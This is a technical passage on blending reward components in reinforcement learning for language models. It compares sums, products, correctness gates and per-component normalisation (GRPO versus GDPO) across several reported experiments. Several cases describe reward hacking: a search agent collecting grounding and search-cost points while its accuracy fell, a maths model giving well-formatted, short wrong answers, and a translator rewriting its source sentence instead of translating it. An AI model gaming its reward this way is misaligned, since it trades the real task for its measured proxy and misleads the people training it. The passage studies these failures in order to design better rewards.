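Given the trouble gates cause, a designer might instead sum the rewards and adjust their weights. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA compared the two approaches. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The length limit is much easier to satisfy. In a related run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

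The researchers wanted the model to put correctness first, so they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME, a set of hard contest problems, the first two reductions moved the share of overlong responses by 0.4 points or less under GRPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase it. The model clearly began to write longer answers to AIME problems only when the weight reached 0.25.

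They then went back to the length reward and gave it only for correct answers. The table shows the results for AIME and for MATH, an easier benchmark. "Too long" means over 4,000 tokens. GDPO, their variant of GRPO, rescales each reward separately before adding them.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | MATH accuracy | MATH too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
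| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

The gate allowed far more long answers on AIME than on MATH, and an example with invented figures suggests why. If the model solves a hard problem 55% of the time with long reasoning and 20% of the time with short reasoning, then without a gate a long attempt earns 0.55 on average and a short one earns 0.20 plus the length weight. The short attempt earns more at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, and less only at 0.25. With a gate and a length weight of 1, the short attempt earns 0.20 × 2 = 0.40 on average, so the long attempt earns more. On an easy problem, with success rates of 95% for long reasoning and 92% for short, the gated reward still strongly favours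 the short attempt.

The same reasoning explains why Liu and colleagues found that the share of overlong answers rose steadily as they lowered the weight on the gated reward. Under a gate, a long attempt has a higher expected reward than a short one when its success rate is more than 1 plus the length weight times the short attempt's. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 lowers that factor from 2 to 1.25, so each reduction should favor long attempts on more problems. The gate therefore made the weight's effect more predictable, even though it made the components more dependent on each other.

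The evidence that gating improves accuracy is much weaker. Under GRPO, the gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points on AIME and lowered it by 0 to 1.1 points on the paper's other four mathematics benchmarks, so the average change was close to zero. Under GDPO, the average gain was 1.4 points. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so 3.1 points is about one problem. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs in their tool-calling experiment but report no average over runs for the mathematics benchmarks. The effect on length is large enough to take seriously, but any effect on accuracy seems to depend on the training algorithm.

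A gate covers only the components it links. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and added a length reward that was given only when the code passed every test. They then added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. Under GRPO on the CodeContests benchmark, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, and the test pass rate rose from 63.2% to 65.6%. But the share of overlong responses rose from 14.2% to 19.3%, and it also rose on two of the other three benchmarks. The new component therefore affected response length, which it did not measure, and the existing gate did not prevent this.

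### Sums against products

Liang and colleagues compared their method of combining policies, mentioned earlier, with two baselines: GRPO with the sum of the rewards and GRPO with their product. In one experiment, they trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for choosing the right option and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags. Each reward was 0 or 1, so the product was 1 only when a response earned both. The table gives results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

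| Model | Format before training | Format, sum | Format, product | Both right, sum | Both right, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0% | 17.0% | 27.7% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 37.3% | 77.5% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.0% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 27.5% | 24.1% |

Whether the sum or the product of the scores worked better depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the sum doubled format compliance, while the product did not change it. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the product did better.

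This is the reverse of what one would expect. A product pays nothing until the model produces a response that succeeds on both counts, so it should struggle most with a model that starts at 0% on format. That model was DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. (The 0% comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token. The varied samples used in training must have included some formatted responses, or the product could not have taught the format.)

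The Qwen result is also odd because the same product-trained model followed the format 98.3% of the time on ScienceQA, an easier set of questions. It had learned the format but failed to use it on harder questions. One possible explanation is that multiplying the scores gives little reward for formatting an answer that is probably wrong, so the model may never have learned to format its answers to difficult questions. But the DeepSeek model had the same incentive, so this cannot fully explain the result.

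Liang and colleagues report no repeat runs, so a second training run might have come out differently. GPQA's main set has 448 questions, so a gap of 10 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The table safely supports only the conclusion that a team should not reuse a combination rule from another model without checking it.

On tool calling, where a model has to call the right software function with the right arguments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 88.2% format compliance with the product of the rewards and 64.4% with their sum. Accuracy was nearly the same on the measure that ignores formatting errors, at 51.0% and 51.3%. Some of the difference in format compliance may come from the effective weights, because switching from a sum to a product also changes the importance of each component. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. The right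 format therefore adds 1 to the reward for a perfect tool call in an equally weighted sum, but 3 in a product of the raw scores, where a perfect call in the wrong format earns nothing.

Negative scores cause a further problem if a team multiplies the raw scores. A well-formatted call with a correctness score of −2 gets −2, while the same call in the wrong format gets 0, so the product rewards bad formatting whenever the correctness score is negative. Shifting all scores to be at least zero removes this problem.

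The two rules gave almost identical results with reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose scores vary continuously. On Alpaca prompts, the sum gave 3.03 for helpfulness and 3.49 for harmlessness, and the product gave 3.02 and 3.48. The choice of rule evidently matters much less in some blends than in others.

### Switches and constraints

Developers used rules of this kind before GRPO existed. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes a piecewise reward built from a safety model and a helpfulness model. If a prompt was likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the response's safety score fell below 0.15, training used the safety score. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score, so on an ordinary prompt, raising a response's safety score from 0.5 to 0.9 did not change the reward. For R1, DeepSeek later chose between two reward models based on the prompt alone.

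Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues at Peking University published the same year, uses a *constraint*. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average harm, scored by a separate cost model, below a limit. The training objective is

average helpfulness − λ × (average harm − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below, but never drops below zero. At any moment, the combined reward is a weighted sum. But the weight on harm changes during training, and how it changes depends on how the other component affects the policy.

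In the example with three responses (unsafe compliance, refusal and a safe useful answer), suppose the team requires unsafe compliance to stay at or below 10%. Without a helpfulness reward, the safety component must multiply the probability of safe responses by 13.5 before rescaling. With the helpfulness reward, which multiplies the probability of helpful responses by 10, the safety factor must rise to 63.5. The share of unsafe answers is 10% in both cases. From a leave-one-out run, the team would therefore conclude that helpfulness has no effect on safety, but the algorithm has offset that effect by raising the safety factor. The helpfulness reward does change the share of safe useful answers, which is 53% with the reward and 11% without it.

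If the policy already meets the limit, λ falls to zero and the safety component has no effect. A team that tested the component on such a policy might wrongly conclude that they could drop it.

A constraint of this kind applies to the average, so many harmless answers can make up for a few very harmful ones. Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as hard to optimise and often unstable, but they did not include one among their baselines. The more recent rules in this section, the gated length reward and the gate described next, instead set conditions on each response separately.

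### A search agent that collected the easy points

The five-component reward mentioned earlier comes from Verma's *What Broke & Why*, which describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma first rewarded only F1, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer. The agent could raise that score by guessing better from memory, without searching better. So he added a bonus for *grounding*, which checks whether the words of the answer appear in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

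The first version of the rule was a weighted sum. Around step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions on average. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, the grounding measure was near 88%, and the agent was making about one search per question. It seemed to be researching carefully, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, training collapsed into overlong, truncated responses. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

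Verma blames the structure of the reward, in which each behavioural term added reward whether or not the answer was right. The second collapse suggests that the length limit was not the root cause, but it does not rule out a poor choice of weights. Verma argues, but does not show experimentally, that retuning the weights would only move the problem elsewhere.

He replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding bonus − penalties)

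where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0.5 at zero to 0.73 at one. The factor in front of the bracket is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation. He prefers the smooth gate to an on-off one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that reason is mistaken for GRPO, which treats the reward as a number and never differentiates it. His other reason is better: a partly correct answer earns part of the behavioural reward, so the agent gets some guidance before it can answer perfectly.

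His tests of the design, and how far each one got, were as follows.

| Change to the full recipe | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed and searched excessively; stopped near step 600 |
| Weighted sum, no gate | Survived, but performance declined |
| Gate of constant strength | Worst of the structural changes |
| No Clip-Cov (a method for keeping the policy's outputs varied) | Survived, but progress was erratic |
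| No grounding bonus | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
| No search-cost penalty | Paused near step 250 |
| No duplicate-query penalty | Not yet run |

The single-component run would have been misleading here, because F1 alone collapsed even though it is the core of the reward that worked. The leave-one-out runs for the individual behavioural terms could have shown what each term contributes to the blend, but Verma acknowledges that none of them finished.

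This is one practitioner's self-published record, and its chapters on the search agent omit the number of seeds (independent runs of the same configuration) behind each result. In a later chapter, Verma calculates that reliably detecting a five-point difference takes about 16 seeds per configuration, and he warns that one seed cannot show that a method is stable. The record is also inconsistent: one chapter describes the ungated run as collapsing, while the table of tests lists it as surviving. Two evaluations of his best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a wider gap than the fall in accuracy that revealed the exploitation. The case is a good illustration of how a policy can exploit a summed reward, but we cannot use it to measure how much a gate helps.

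### What a gate costs

A gate deliberately makes components depend on one another so that a policy can no longer collect the easy rewards while failing the task, as Verma's agent did. This is often a good trade-off. Separability makes a reward easier to test, but it doesn't fix a reward that gives credit for well-formatted wrong answers.

The drawback of a strict correctness gate is greatest when the model rarely succeeds. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains no correct answer in 85% of cases, and in those groups the gate gives no reward for any other component. Verma recommends imitation training, partial credit or easier problems first, so that the gate opens often enough for the model to learn from it.

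A gate can also switch off penalties that a team wanted to keep. Under Verma's formula, a wrong answer after twenty near-identical searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer after a single search. For agents that operate websites, he gates only extras such as efficiency, and keeps the penalties for unsafe actions, malformed calls and loops outside the gate.

Any trial of a gated component needs the gate in place and a policy that opens it about as often as the policy in the planned run will. A format bonus given only for correct answers may look negligible at 10% accuracy but be one of the strongest influences on the policy by the time accuracy reaches 90%.

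## Checking how scores become training updates

The components of a blended reward can change one another's effect on training even when the reward is a plain weighted sum, with no gates or products. To compute advantages, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards, which depends on all the components.

### One divisor for every component

For two components with weights w1 and w2, the variance of the total within a group is

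Var(R) = w1² Var(r1) + w2² Var(r2) + 2 w1 w2 Cov(r1, r2)

A third component would add its own variance and its covariance with each of the other two. GRPO divides by the square root of Var(R), written SD(R), so component 1 adds

w1 × (r1 − group mean of r1) / SD(R)

to a rollout's advantage. Adding another component changes SD(R), and therefore changes this amount, even if nobody touches r1 or w1.

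Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt and only the first is correct. The correctness scores are (1, 0, 0, 0), and training on correctness alone gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The team then adds a format score with equal weight. The correct answer is badly formatted and the three wrong ones are well formatted, so the format scores are (0, 1, 1, 1). Every total is now 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this group.

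The weighted sum is partly responsible, because equal weights give a correct, badly formatted answer the same total as a wrong, well-formatted one. Dividing by the standard deviation adds another problem if the team changes the format weight slightly. At a weight of 0.99, the totals are 1, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation restores the original advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 in full. At 1.01, the advantages are −1.73 and 0.58, so the policy learns just as strongly to avoid the correct answer. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, describe the general risk that negative covariance between components can shrink the shared divisor towards zero, which turns noise into large advantages.

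Uncorrelated components affect each other too. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two are correct and four are well formatted, including one of the correct ones. Adding the format score raises the standard deviation of the total from 0.43 to 0.66, so correctness contributes about a third less to each advantage than it did alone. Under the idealised policy, the mean score of each independent component could be worked out separately.

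This shrinkage is milder than it looks, because GRPO divides both components by the same number, so the weights still set their relative influence within a group. The shrinkage does change how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts and to the KL penalty. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so they would largely undo the change if every prompt's advantages shrank by the same factor, but the divisor differs between prompts.

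Differences in scale cause more trouble. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a component's score and the GRPO advantage in a large group. With equal weights, it is

(Var(ri) + sum of ri's covariances with the other components) / (SD(R) × SD(ri))

For a component trained alone, this is always 1. For two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the values are 0.20 and 0.98, so the component that varies less has little effect on the advantage.

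Ichihara and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured translation accuracy, and the other, which varied more, measured readability. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote the sentence in easier English instead of translating it and scored 0.99 for readability.

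Normalising each reward separately brought readability to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. An AI judge compared translations from the trained and untrained models, and it preferred the trained model's 68.8% of the time with separate normalisation and 35.6% of the time with GRPO. Lowering the weight on readability would also have reduced its influence, so the comparison is better evidence that scale matters than that separate normalisation is the best way to correct for differences in scale.

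### Normalising each component first

The GDPO method of Liu and colleagues also normalises each component within the group. It then adds the results, using the team's weights, and normalises the sum across the whole batch of prompts. The paper motivates the method with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table gives the advantages of the two rollouts, leaving out the final batch step. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. With the population version used elsewhere here, 0.71 would become 1.)

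| Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 1, earned on different rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a group of two rollouts, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout wins on one reward or on both. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, dividing by the standard deviation of the two rollouts' total rewards keeps only the sign of their difference. Liu and colleagues argue that winning on both rewards should produce a stronger update, which seems reasonable.

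But the example does not favour GDPO over GRPO without the division, because their advantages differ only by a constant factor of 1.41 in every row. Liu and colleagues recognise that omitting the division separates these cases, but they also argue that GDPO produces many more distinct sets of advantages with more rollouts or more rewards. That count is weak evidence of a better training signal, since adding a random number to every reward would also increase it.

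*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning at Apple, makes a related complaint about graded scores. It proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two responses with the same total, however different their component scores are. But a weighted sum is meant to treat such responses as equal. A team that chooses the weights has decided which combinations of scores are equally good, and an algorithm that treats those combinations differently is following some other rule.

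### The tool-calling and mathematics experiments

The evidence for GDPO is therefore mostly experimental. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software functions, running 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark for this task.

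| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures. On the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, it gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

During training, the version without the division matched GDPO's correctness reward and exceeded GRPO's, but it never learned the format. The different scales of the two rewards may explain this. If one call in a group of four is perfect and the others are completely wrong, the perfect call's advantage is 4.5 without the division. If all four calls are equally correct but only one has the right format, that call's advantage is 0.75. The division would make these two advantages equal. The shared divisor couples the components, but here it may also have kept the correctness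 reward from overwhelming the format reward.

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three models with the correctness and length rewards described earlier, without the gate, and tested them on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in 4, and they tied in one. The gains were largest for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, which scored higher with GDPO on every benchmark, by 3.2 points on average. On AIME, this model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. The average gain was 0.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 0.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

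The results for length were more consistent. GDPO produced a smaller share of overlong responses in all 15 comparisons.

### What separate normalisation changes

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can learn from groups in which every total is the same. Their example has three rollouts with scores of (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. They write that GDPO would give these rollouts non-zero advantages. Their own equation 5, which adds the normalised scores, gives a different answer:

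- First reward: 0.58, 0.58, −1.15
- Second reward: −0.58, −0.58, 1.15
- Sum: 0, 0, 0

The same happens for any two equally weighted components that add up to the same total in every rollout. Between rollouts, one component goes up by exactly as much as the other goes down, so the two have the same standard deviation and still cancel after normalisation. GDPO would therefore recover none of the lost correctness signal in the earlier group of four. With unequal weights, or with three or more components, separate normalisation can give non-zero advantages to a group with tied totals.

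GDPO does change the relative weights of the components. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, if we treat the normalising statistics as constants, GDPO in effect multiplies each component's weight by 1/SD(rk), separately for each prompt. A component that varies little on a prompt therefore gets a larger weight there, but one that doesn't vary at all contributes nothing.

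For example, suppose correctness and length have equal weights. Of 16 responses, 8 are correct, and only one response, which is correct, exceeds the length limit.

| Response | Number | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | 7 | 2 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 8 | 1 | −0.88 | −0.74 |
| Correct, too long | 1 | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 |

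GRPO treats the overlong correct answer and a short wrong answer alike, as the equal weights imply. GDPO penalises the overlong correct answer almost four times as heavily as the short wrong one, because breaking the limit is rare in this group. This would help explain why GDPO-trained models wrote so few overlong responses. It also means that the trade-off between correctness and length shifts during training, because GDPO penalises each violation more heavily as violations become rarer.

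Some designers reject separate normalisation for this reason. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) centres each component separately but divides them all by a common scale, because standardising each one separately would erase the relative sizes the designer chose.

### The batch step couples the components again

GDPO normalises the components, adds them, and then divides the sums by their standard deviation across the batch. This divisor again depends on every component's variance and every covariance. Liu and colleagues included this step to stop advantages from growing with the number of rewards, and found that runs without it occasionally failed to converge.

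The batch step changes the advantages even when there is only one reward component. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if a reward varies in only M of the B groups in a batch, its GDPO advantages are √(B/M) times its GRPO advantages. If correctness is the only reward and varies in a quarter of the groups, because the other prompts are too easy or too hard, GDPO doubles its advantages. Adding an equally weighted, uncorrelated format reward that varies in every group raises the variance of the summed scores from 0.25 to 1.25 and lowers the multiplier on correctness from 2 to 0.89. Correctness then has less than half its earlier effect on the advantages, although its weight and normalised scores are unchanged.

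Normalising components separately also doesn't remove the correlation between them. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1, length has a weight of 0.3, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. If we normalise each score and add them using these weights, the advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with correctness and, despite the low weight on length, 0.88 with length.

Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this is a fault depends on what the weight is supposed to mean. If it is the value of one raw point on a component, correlation needs no correction, and adding the raw rewards before normalising, as GRPO does, applies the weights as intended. If the weight should apply only to the part of a component that others do not duplicate, the algorithm has to remove the correlation first.

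Olaleye and colleagues transformed the normalised scores so that they were uncorrelated before adding them. In one mathematics experiment, the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98, and the format reward had a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the other. The transformation gave the format reward an effective weight of −2.01, which trained the policy to format its answers worse, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. They prove that, with these weights, the effective weight of the lighter reward becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55.

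### The evidence for and against separate normalisation

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar et al., 2026) compares normalising two rewards separately with adding them before normalising. The two runs were otherwise identical, and both trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics without an answer key. One reward measured how many of the other rollouts reached the same final answer, and the other measured the model's confidence in its own words. Each had a weight of 0.5.

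| Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) | Added first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 69.4% | 73.0% |
| Step 280 | 46.5% | 67.2% |

Joarder and colleagues also measured how strongly each reward pushed on the probabilities of the model's words. When they added the rewards together before normalising, the push from confidence was 10 to 20 times as large as the push from agreement. When they normalised each reward separately, the two were similar in size. This is good evidence for the mechanism because they measured the imbalance directly instead of inferring it from accuracy.

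It is weaker evidence for separate normalisation as a remedy. Each result comes from a single run, and Joarder and colleagues did not vary the weights. The scale of the confidence score depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, so giving it the same raw weight as the agreement score was arbitrary. Cutting the weight on confidence by a factor of ten or more might have worked just as well.

Other comparisons favour GDPO. Chen and colleagues report that average accuracy on questions about images was about 2% higher with GDPO than with GRPO, and Ye and colleagues report an improvement in captioning.

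Verma reached the opposite conclusion with his search agent. He tried four successive variants that normalised each reward channel separately, and none matched his earlier recipe, which combined the channels into one gated reward before normalising.

| Variant | What happened |
|---|---|
| Five separate channels | Failed |
| Channels for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| Strategy channels with a gate | Ran out of memory near step 213 |
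| Channels based on marginal usefulness | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma attributes the failures to correlated channels. An agent that searches well also tends to support its answers better and to spend more on searches, so the separately normalised rewards conflict. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even in a plain sum a reward for good answers conflicts with a penalty for searching, and separate normalisation changes only how strongly each one affects the update.

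His other diagnosis, that the answer-accuracy signal became diluted, is more convincing. He designed his gated reward so that accuracy dominated. If five uncorrelated channels have equal weights after normalisation, each has a correlation of only 0.45 with the combined advantage. Applied to a reward built around accuracy, this gives the main objective no more influence than any other channel.

There is too little evidence to settle the matter. Running out of memory is not evidence about normalisation, Verma lists no measured best score for the first two variants, and the recipe he compared them with also included Clip-Cov. He limits his conclusion to this kind of task and says the method may work when the channels are uncorrelated.

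These results are compatible. Separate normalisation pulls the components towards equal influence before the weights apply. That helped Joarder and colleagues, whose confidence reward dominated only because of its scale, but it probably worsened Verma's results, because the accuracy reward was supposed to dominate. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether a team intended the differences in scale between its components.

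### The weight that a single-component run cannot test

When a team trains on one component alone with GRPO, that component's weight cancels out. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.1, so the advantages stay the same. A format reward trains the policy the same way with a weight of 0.1 as with a weight of 10. So using the blend's weight in the single-component run does not make the two runs comparable.

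Suppose half of the responses to each prompt are well formatted. If format is the only reward, GRPO gives those responses an advantage of 1 and the others −1, whatever the reward's weight. Now suppose format has a weight of 0.1 in a blend where correctness has a weight of 1. If half of the responses are correct, and correctness is uncorrelated with format, the format reward raises or lowers the advantage by only about 0.1. If the responses are all wrong or all correct, correctness adds nothing to the standard deviation, and the advantages are again 1 and −1, based on format alone. A team that chose a weight of 0.1 to limit the influence of format therefore still trains strongly on format for every prompt that is too hard or too easy for the model, unless it filters those prompts out.

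GDPO handles this case better because it does not raise format to full strength where correctness is constant. Where both vary, it keeps format at a tenth of correctness's influence. If correctness varies in a quarter of the groups, format adds or subtracts about 0.2 in every group.

A single-component run therefore tests the component at an effective weight that the team did not choose and the blend will not reproduce. The run can underestimate the component's effect in the blend as well as overestimate it. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on a reward for faithfulness to the prompt, a reward for human preference, and a blend of the two under GDPO. Training on preference alone made the images less faithful, but the blend improved faithfulness more than the faithfulness reward did alone over the same number of steps. The two single-component runs would have led a team to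 expect the blend to do worse on faithfulness than the faithfulness reward alone, though normalisation may not be the cause of the difference.

A team can measure the change in effective weight before training by sampling groups of responses from the starting policy, scoring them on every component, and computing the advantages with and without the new one. The result describes only the start of training, because each component's spread changes as the policy learns. For example, a format score has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half of the responses earn it, and 0.1 when 99% do.

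## Checking which responses the policy still produces during training

A reward component affects training only through the scores it gives to rollouts. If the policy never samples a response, no reward can make that response more likely. The other components help determine which responses the policy samples, so they can remove examples this component needs or supply ones that were missing.

### What a group of rollouts can teach

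For the idealised policy in the second section, a reward can change the probability of any response, even one too rare for a training run to sample. The order of the components also doesn't matter there, because a product is the same in any order.

In a real run, a response with probability p appears at least once in a group of G rollouts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. In a group of eight, a response with 10% probability appears 57% of the time, and one with 0.1% probability appears 0.8% of the time.

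In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence by changing how often a model produced a target line of film dialogue before reinforcement learning began. The reward was 1 for a response that contained the exact line. Supervised training made the line more likely in some models and almost impossible in others. During reinforcement learning, the models that were more likely to produce the line learned it quickly, while the others never did.

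Among the unmodified models, Qwen2-7B started with a probability of about 3.5% and succeeded after a plateau of 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed. A team that tried this reward on Qwen2-7B for only 30 steps would have concluded that it did nothing.

Clay and colleagues also report that a denser reward, which gives partial credit for text close to the target, can teach a model a behaviour it almost never produced before. In a blended reward, a second component can have the same effect if it moves the policy towards responses that the first component rewards.

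Under GRPO, correctness also affects the advantages only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the share of such groups is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

### Easy rewards that crowd out correct answers

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a run in which correct answers became rare. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and three rewards with equal weights:

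- *Accuracy* was 1 for a correct final answer.
- *Format* was 1 for a response made up of a reasoning block followed by an answer block.
- *Length* was 1 up to 2,800 tokens and then fell steadily to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and soon most were wrong but well formatted and within the length limit. Yuan and colleagues call this *aggregation-induced reward hacking*, because it can happen even if each reward measures what it should.

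If every prompt had the same success rate, the share of mixed groups (those with both right and wrong answers) would have fallen from about 91% at an accuracy of 0.258 to 53% at 0.090. These are upper limits, because at a given average accuracy, differences in difficulty between prompts reduce the share of mixed groups. For example, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time produces a mixed group only 8% of the time.

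Some signal remained, though. GRPO partly compensates for the rarity of correct answers by giving each one a larger advantage. With correctness as the only reward, a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.73 for each of two correct answers. Even at an accuracy of 0.090, the policy might have recovered if the blend had consistently rewarded its correct answers.

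The blended reward did not always favor correct answers. Suppose seven rollouts are wrong but well formatted and short, so each scores 2. If the eighth is correct, well formatted and short, it scores 3 and has an advantage of 2.65. If it is correct but breaks the format and reaches the token limit just as it finishes, it scores 1 and has an advantage of −2.65. The untrained model followed the format in only 26% of its benchmark responses, so many of its correct answers were probably badly formatted early in training.

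### Did the run get stuck, or did it follow its weights?

An unfinished response loses all three points, so long reasoning is risky. Suppose long reasoning on a hard problem finishes in time in 60% of attempts and gives the right answer in 40%. It averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 = 1.6 points. A short guess that is right 5% of the time averages 2.05. Equal weights therefore favour guessing on this problem, and the policy could abandon long reasoning even if training never gets stuck in a local optimum.

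The benchmark results help distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows average scores over three sets of mathematics problems (MATH-500, AMC and AIME) and the equal-weight total calculated from them. DRBO is an older method that adjusts weights during training, and the version shown here gives more weight to components that have recently improved. AMRP is Yuan and colleagues' proposed method.

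| Training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 25.6% | 56.4% | 1.38 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 2.26 |
| GRPO, accuracy weighted twice as heavily | 45.9% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 2.40 |
| GRPO, DRBO weights | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 2.42 |
| GRPO, AMRP weights | 60.7% | 70.2% | 69.3% | 2.00 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 2.25 |
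| PPO, equal weights | 54.3% | 53.5% | 55.8% | 1.64 |

Two GRPO runs with other weights did better than the equal-weight run on all three components. The equal-weight run therefore ended with a worse policy, by its own blended reward, than the same model could reach from the same starting point. This supports the claim that the run got stuck. But on these benchmarks, the AMRP policy has a lower equal-weight total than the policy it is supposed to improve on, although most people training a mathematics model would prefer the AMRP policy's trade-off.

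In the table, GRPO and GDPO used the same reward weights and reached almost the same total reward (2.26 and 2.25), but their accuracy differed by 15 points. A team that saw only the blended reward could not have detected this difference.

The starting model also mattered. Under the same equal-weight blend and GRPO, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9%, and its format score rose from 20% to 98%. This model had much less accuracy to lose. Its length score also rose from 69% to 98%, so the accuracy gain may have come only from finishing more answers.

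We cannot tell whether the blend caused Qwen's loss of 18 points, because Yuan and colleagues did not train a model on correctness alone. They compared their method only with the untrained model, fixed weights and two versions of DRBO. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10⁻⁵, 14 times the rate in *Agent World Model* (2026), which describes tool-using agents also trained with GRPO. Large updates might have reduced accuracy under any reward, and so might the limit of 3,000 tokens.

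The results suggest that the blend is responsible, since doubling the relative weight on accuracy reduced the loss from 18 points to 10. A correctness-only run would have settled the question with little extra compute.

### Weights that change during the run

AMRP, short for Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, recalculates the weights as training proceeds. For each component i it keeps running estimates of the mean score μi, the standard deviation σi and the latest change in the mean Δi. From these it computes

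Si = softplus(ks × (average of all the means − μi))

Vi = 1 + λσi / (μi + ε)

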